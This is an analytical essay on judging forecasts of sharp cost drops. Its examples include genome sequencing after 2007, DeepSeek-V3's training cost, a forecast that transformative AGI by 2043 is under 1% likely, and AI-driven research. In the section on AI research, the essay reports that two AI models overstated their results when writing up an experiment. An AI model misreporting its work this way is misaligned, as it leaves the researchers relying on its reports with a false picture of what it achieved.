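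That is 32% of the trends, but the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

Few of the trends concern cost, and the cost evidence shows no clear large break. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. Eli Whitney's cotton gin put the amount of cotton a worker could process 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, though the researchers doubt that cost broke sharply from its own trend. The price of English books dropped steeply after the invention of the printing press, but the earlier price trend is too unclear to show how unusual the drop was.

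Years of progress are also a poor unit for measuring sharp drops in costs that already fall quickly. If a cost normally falls 1% a year, an extra fall of 63% puts it a hundred years ahead of schedule. A cost that normally falls fourfold a year would need an extra millionfold fall to get even ten years ahead.

Some breaks in a trend are single jumps, while others start a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who expects a break has to say which kind, because a single tenfold drop leaves a cost ten times lower than it would have been, while a faster decline keeps widening the gap between the new cost and the old trend.

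### DNA sequencing after 2007

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in an organism's DNA. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected data on sequencing costs from the laboratories it funds. The figures in the table come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| October | Cost per human genome | Fall since the previous October |
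|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $10.5 million | 1.3-fold |
| 2007 | $7.1 million | 1.5-fold |
| 2008 | $343,000 | 21-fold |
| 2009 | $70,000 | 4.9-fold |
| 2010 | $29,000 | 2.4-fold |
| 2011 | $7,700 | 3.8-fold |
| 2012 | $6,600 | 1.2-fold |

From 2001 to 2007, the cost fell about 1.5-fold a year, with a volatility of about 0.18. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the 21-fold fall to October 2008 left the cost about 13 typical errors below the trend. Even with the higher volatility they would expect for a cost falling this fast, it was seven typical errors below. Yet the fall equaled only seven years of progress at the old rate, so a forecaster using AI Impacts' thresholds would not have counted that year as a break.

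The cause was a new method. The older machines used the Sanger method, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases in thin tubes, up to 96 at a time. The newer ones read huge numbers of much shorter fragments at once on a single surface. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so laboratories have to read each part of the genome more often. NHGRI's estimate allows for this:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

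Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a million bases of DNA fell 104-fold, from $397 to $3.81. But the assumed coverage, which is the average number of times the machine reads each base, rose from 6 to 30, so the cost of sequencing a genome fell only about 21-fold.

The timing of the drop in the table partly reflects how the data were compiled. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the figures cover only older machines through October 2007 and only newer ones from January 2008, although the first of the newer machines had been on sale since 2005. But costs also broke from the earlier trend over a longer period, falling nearly 200-fold between October 2005 and October 2009, when that trend would have produced about a sixfold fall.

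The later figures also describe a slightly different product, because NHGRI assumes for them that a laboratory can compare its data with an existing human genome, which makes the job easier. Both before and after the break, NHGRI leaves out the cost of developing new technology and most of the analysis that follows sequencing, so these exclusions do not explain the break.

### What forecasters could have known

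Three years before the break, NHGRI (2004) announced $38 million in grants for cheaper sequencing. It expected 11 of the funded teams to develop technologies to sequence a genome for about $100,000 within five years. Extending the trend in the institute's own costs from 2001 to 2004 would have given about $1.3 million for October 2009. The actual cost fell below $100,000 between July and October of that year, almost exactly on schedule. The forecast was impressive, but funders announce many goals, and one success is weak evidence of how often they meet them.

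By 2005 there was also physical evidence. One of the grant recipients, 454 Life Sciences, had a machine that read 25 million bases in a four-hour run, about 90 times as many per hour as a Sanger machine. But Carlson, who tracked sequencing productivity, pointed out that preparing the DNA took another ten hours of skilled work. In *454's Microfabricated Pyrosequencer*, Carlson (2005) estimated that one person could read about 10 million bases a day with the machine, which put it almost exactly on the existing trend.

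Other experts disagreed about how much the machine would save. The head of technology development at one large sequencing centre thought it could cut costs fourfold, but doubted it could yet handle the genomes of mammals. The company's chairman was aiming to sequence a human genome for $100,000, at a time when doing so cost more than 130 times as much.

*Accurate multiplex polony sequencing of an evolved bacterial genome* (2005) describes a second prototype, which used equipment that anyone could buy, and estimates its cost per base at about one-ninth of the conventional cost. If the short fragments required five times the coverage, as NHGRI later assumed, the cost of a human genome would have fallen only by a factor of 1.8. The old trend would have produced the same reduction in less than a year and a half.

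Shendure and Ji (2008) look back on both prototypes as practical and already competitive on cost. A forecaster in 2005 could have argued that a break was plausible because two different machines worked and both had obvious room for improvement. Carlson, for example, saw no reason engineers could not automate the ten hours of preparation. But the evidence did not show how large the break would be or when it would come.

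### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million training run

Costs can appear to drop sharply when two different costs are compared. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that the final training run had used about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.6 million. The cost of AI seemed to have collapsed when this figure was compared with the billions of dollars that American developers were spending.

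DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, earlier research, and experiments with model designs, algorithms and data. The American totals included such expenses, along with chips for running models and training future ones.

The following month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a narrower comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He called V3 "not a unique breakthrough" and described it as an expected result of falling costs. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months before V3, at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much.

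Other estimates of the trend roughly support Amodei. A fourfold yearly fall would halve the cost in six months, and Scher's median rate for catching up with recent models, 16-fold a year, would cut it to a quarter. V3 was somewhat cheaper than either rate implies, but Scher's 80% interval for a year's progress runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, and the top of that range would mean a 14-fold fall in six months.

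Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement, since he ran a competing company and was arguing for American restrictions on chip exports to China. The figure for Sonnet also comes from him. But V3 would fall outside Scher's range only if Sonnet had cost more than about $80 million. DeepSeek's result is good evidence that training costs were still falling quickly, but poor evidence that the decline had sped up.

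### A forecast that needs five orders of magnitude

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) considers whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 for no more than a human would cost, which it takes to be about $25 an hour. It estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 provided about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and would cost perhaps $2.50 an hour to rent at scale, so matching the brain would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

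The cost must fall by at least four or five orders of magnitude to reach $25, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders usually say five. They think the most likely route is one or two orders of magnitude from cheaper computation and three or four from AI that needs less computation than the brain.

The hardware part requires no break in trend. Computation per dollar had been growing by about 27% a year. At that rate, it would increase almost 40-fold in fifteen years, leaving five years to manufacture the chips. They give a 98% chance to a gain of at least tenfold and a 48% chance to a gain of at least a hundredfold.

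They are much less sure how much computation human-level AI will need. They divide the possibilities into ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOP per second or less to 10²⁵ or more, and give each a 10% chance. The table shows how the two estimates combine.

| FLOP per second needed | Cost per hour on 2023 chips | Hardware gain that brings it below $25 | Chance of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | $25 | tenfold | 98% |
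| 10¹⁷ | $250 | hundredfold | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | thousandfold | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | 10,000-fold | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | at least $250,000 | more than 10,000-fold | counted as zero |

Each of the first four rows has a 10% chance, so the total is about 16%. The coarse steps affect this total. A tenfold hardware gain brings the cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to exactly $25, and the calculation appears to count this and similar cases as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the total to about 25%.

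The assumed computing requirement matters more than hardware progress. Even if a thousandfold hardware gain were certain, the chance of getting below $25 would be only 30%, because the other assumed levels of computing would remain too expensive.

### Does the forecast start from the right cost?

A critic objected in an online exchange that the estimate of the brain's computation is far too high, since it implies that each signal between two brain cells is equivalent to millions of arithmetic operations. If so, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many visual tasks.

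Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they do not think AI has to simulate brain cells precisely. They added that AI already outperforms people at some tasks. They expect the first human-level systems to be expensive and uneven, as early versions of a technology usually are. Their ten levels allow for AI that needs far less computation than a brain, but the levels are centred on an estimate of the brain's computation, so an error in that estimate would shift the whole range.

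Cotra's biological anchors report starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about what a single H100 provides. At that level, human-level AI would have cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, and the forecast would need no drop in cost. Joseph Carlsmith's survey, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss, gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, or $2.50 to $2.5 million an hour.

The critic also argued that the forecast requires too many things to go right separately. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the 16% by nine other probabilities, such as a 60% chance that researchers invent suitable algorithms, and arrive at 0.4%. The critic compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That would give 1 in 32 instead of 1 in 2, because it ignores that a very good result in one area can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

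Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. This answers the criticism that they treat related events as independent, but it doesn't fully answer the point about compensation. Within the cost step, however, they let cheaper chips make up for a higher computing requirement, and the critic later withdrew part of the objection for a similar reason. The cost step also isn't the only reason the final figure is low, since the result would rise only to 2.5% if that step were certain to succeed.

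Evidence since 2023 supports the critic's view of the starting cost. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to produce a token, so writing 100 tokens a second takes less than 10¹³ FLOP per second. That is over ten million times less than the lower brain estimate. In Ord's data on software tasks, AI agents cost between 40 cents and $350 for each hour a human would have needed.

These costs show that AI can do a good deal of skilled work with far less than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. They do not show what the remaining work will require, since the forecast covers nearly all jobs, including those that no AI can yet do at any price. A forecaster who starts from observed costs can treat the two groups separately, estimating how quickly costs will keep falling along an ordinary trend for work that AI already does, while recognizing that the rest has no starting cost from which to project a decline.

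### AI that does AI research

Many people who expect AI costs to fall faster than the past trend think AI itself will cause the drop. If AI doubled the pace of research on algorithms, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold. After two years, training AI to a given ability would take one-ninth of the computation that the old trend implied. Tadepalli models whether such an acceleration could sustain itself, but a forecaster first needs evidence that AI can find large savings.

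In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

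The test is good evidence against assuming that the first two models could replace researchers at this kind of work. But it covers only one method, and AI could speed up research without inventing anything, for example by writing code or running experiments for human researchers. The measured trend may already include such help. To justify forecasting a sharp drop, a forecaster would need to show that AI's contribution is growing and that the savings it finds also hold in large training runs.

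### Which evidence counts most

The table ranks five kinds of evidence for a sharp drop, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it would rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication of the full cost | A measuring error, a hidden expense or an advantage that only one producer has | The decline may soon stop |
| Binding contract prices | A saving that exists only in projections | The seller may be losing money |
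| A working prototype | A method that does not work | Production may be slow to start or expensive |
| A component budget | A saving larger than the expense it is meant to reduce | The estimates for each part may be wrong |
| Distance from physical limits | A drop that physics forbids | Nobody may know how to get closer to the limit |

The first evidence to look for is replication, because it tests the cost itself. In genome sequencing, several laboratories reported their costs to NHGRI, and companies later sold sequencing at prices that NHGRI describes as often slightly below its own figures. DeepSeek let anyone download V3, so outsiders could check how well the model worked, but not what it had cost to develop. To confirm that cost, another developer would have to train a similar model and include the cost of failed runs and experiments.

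A contract to sell at a lower price is more convincing than a forecast because the seller loses money if the forecast is wrong. The contract has to fix the quantity and quality as well as the price, and it has to run for a long time. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol would not qualify. Long contracts from several competing sellers would make it less likely that the low price is a subsidy, since all of them would have to accept losses for years.

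A prototype's value as evidence depends on how soon it can lower costs across an industry. The first of the new sequencing machines was on sale in 2005, but NHGRI's recorded costs did not fall steeply until 2008. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six major improvements to computer chips that took 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production. They conclude that any large transistor improvement that reaches mass production in the next decade or so almost certainly exists in a laboratory already. In an industry this slow, the lack of a prototype is strong evidence against an early drop in cost.

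A component budget is cheaper to produce than a prototype and can quickly expose an exaggerated claim. Carlson's figures for the 454 machine give a simple example in hours instead of dollars. Preparation took ten hours and the run took four, so eliminating the run time would have shortened the job by only 29%, and any larger saving would have required shorter preparation. A budget can also show that a large drop is possible, but only if the forecaster has a good reason to expect each saving.

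Physical limits can rule out one way of lowering costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a system needing 10²¹ FLOP per second would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour on H100 chips, so it would be unaffordable even if the chips were free. They give less than a 1% chance that more efficient transistors could reduce the electricity cost enough by 2043, because thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy an ordinary transistor uses. Nobody knows the least computation that a given ability requires, so forecasters cannot apply a comparable limit to algorithms.
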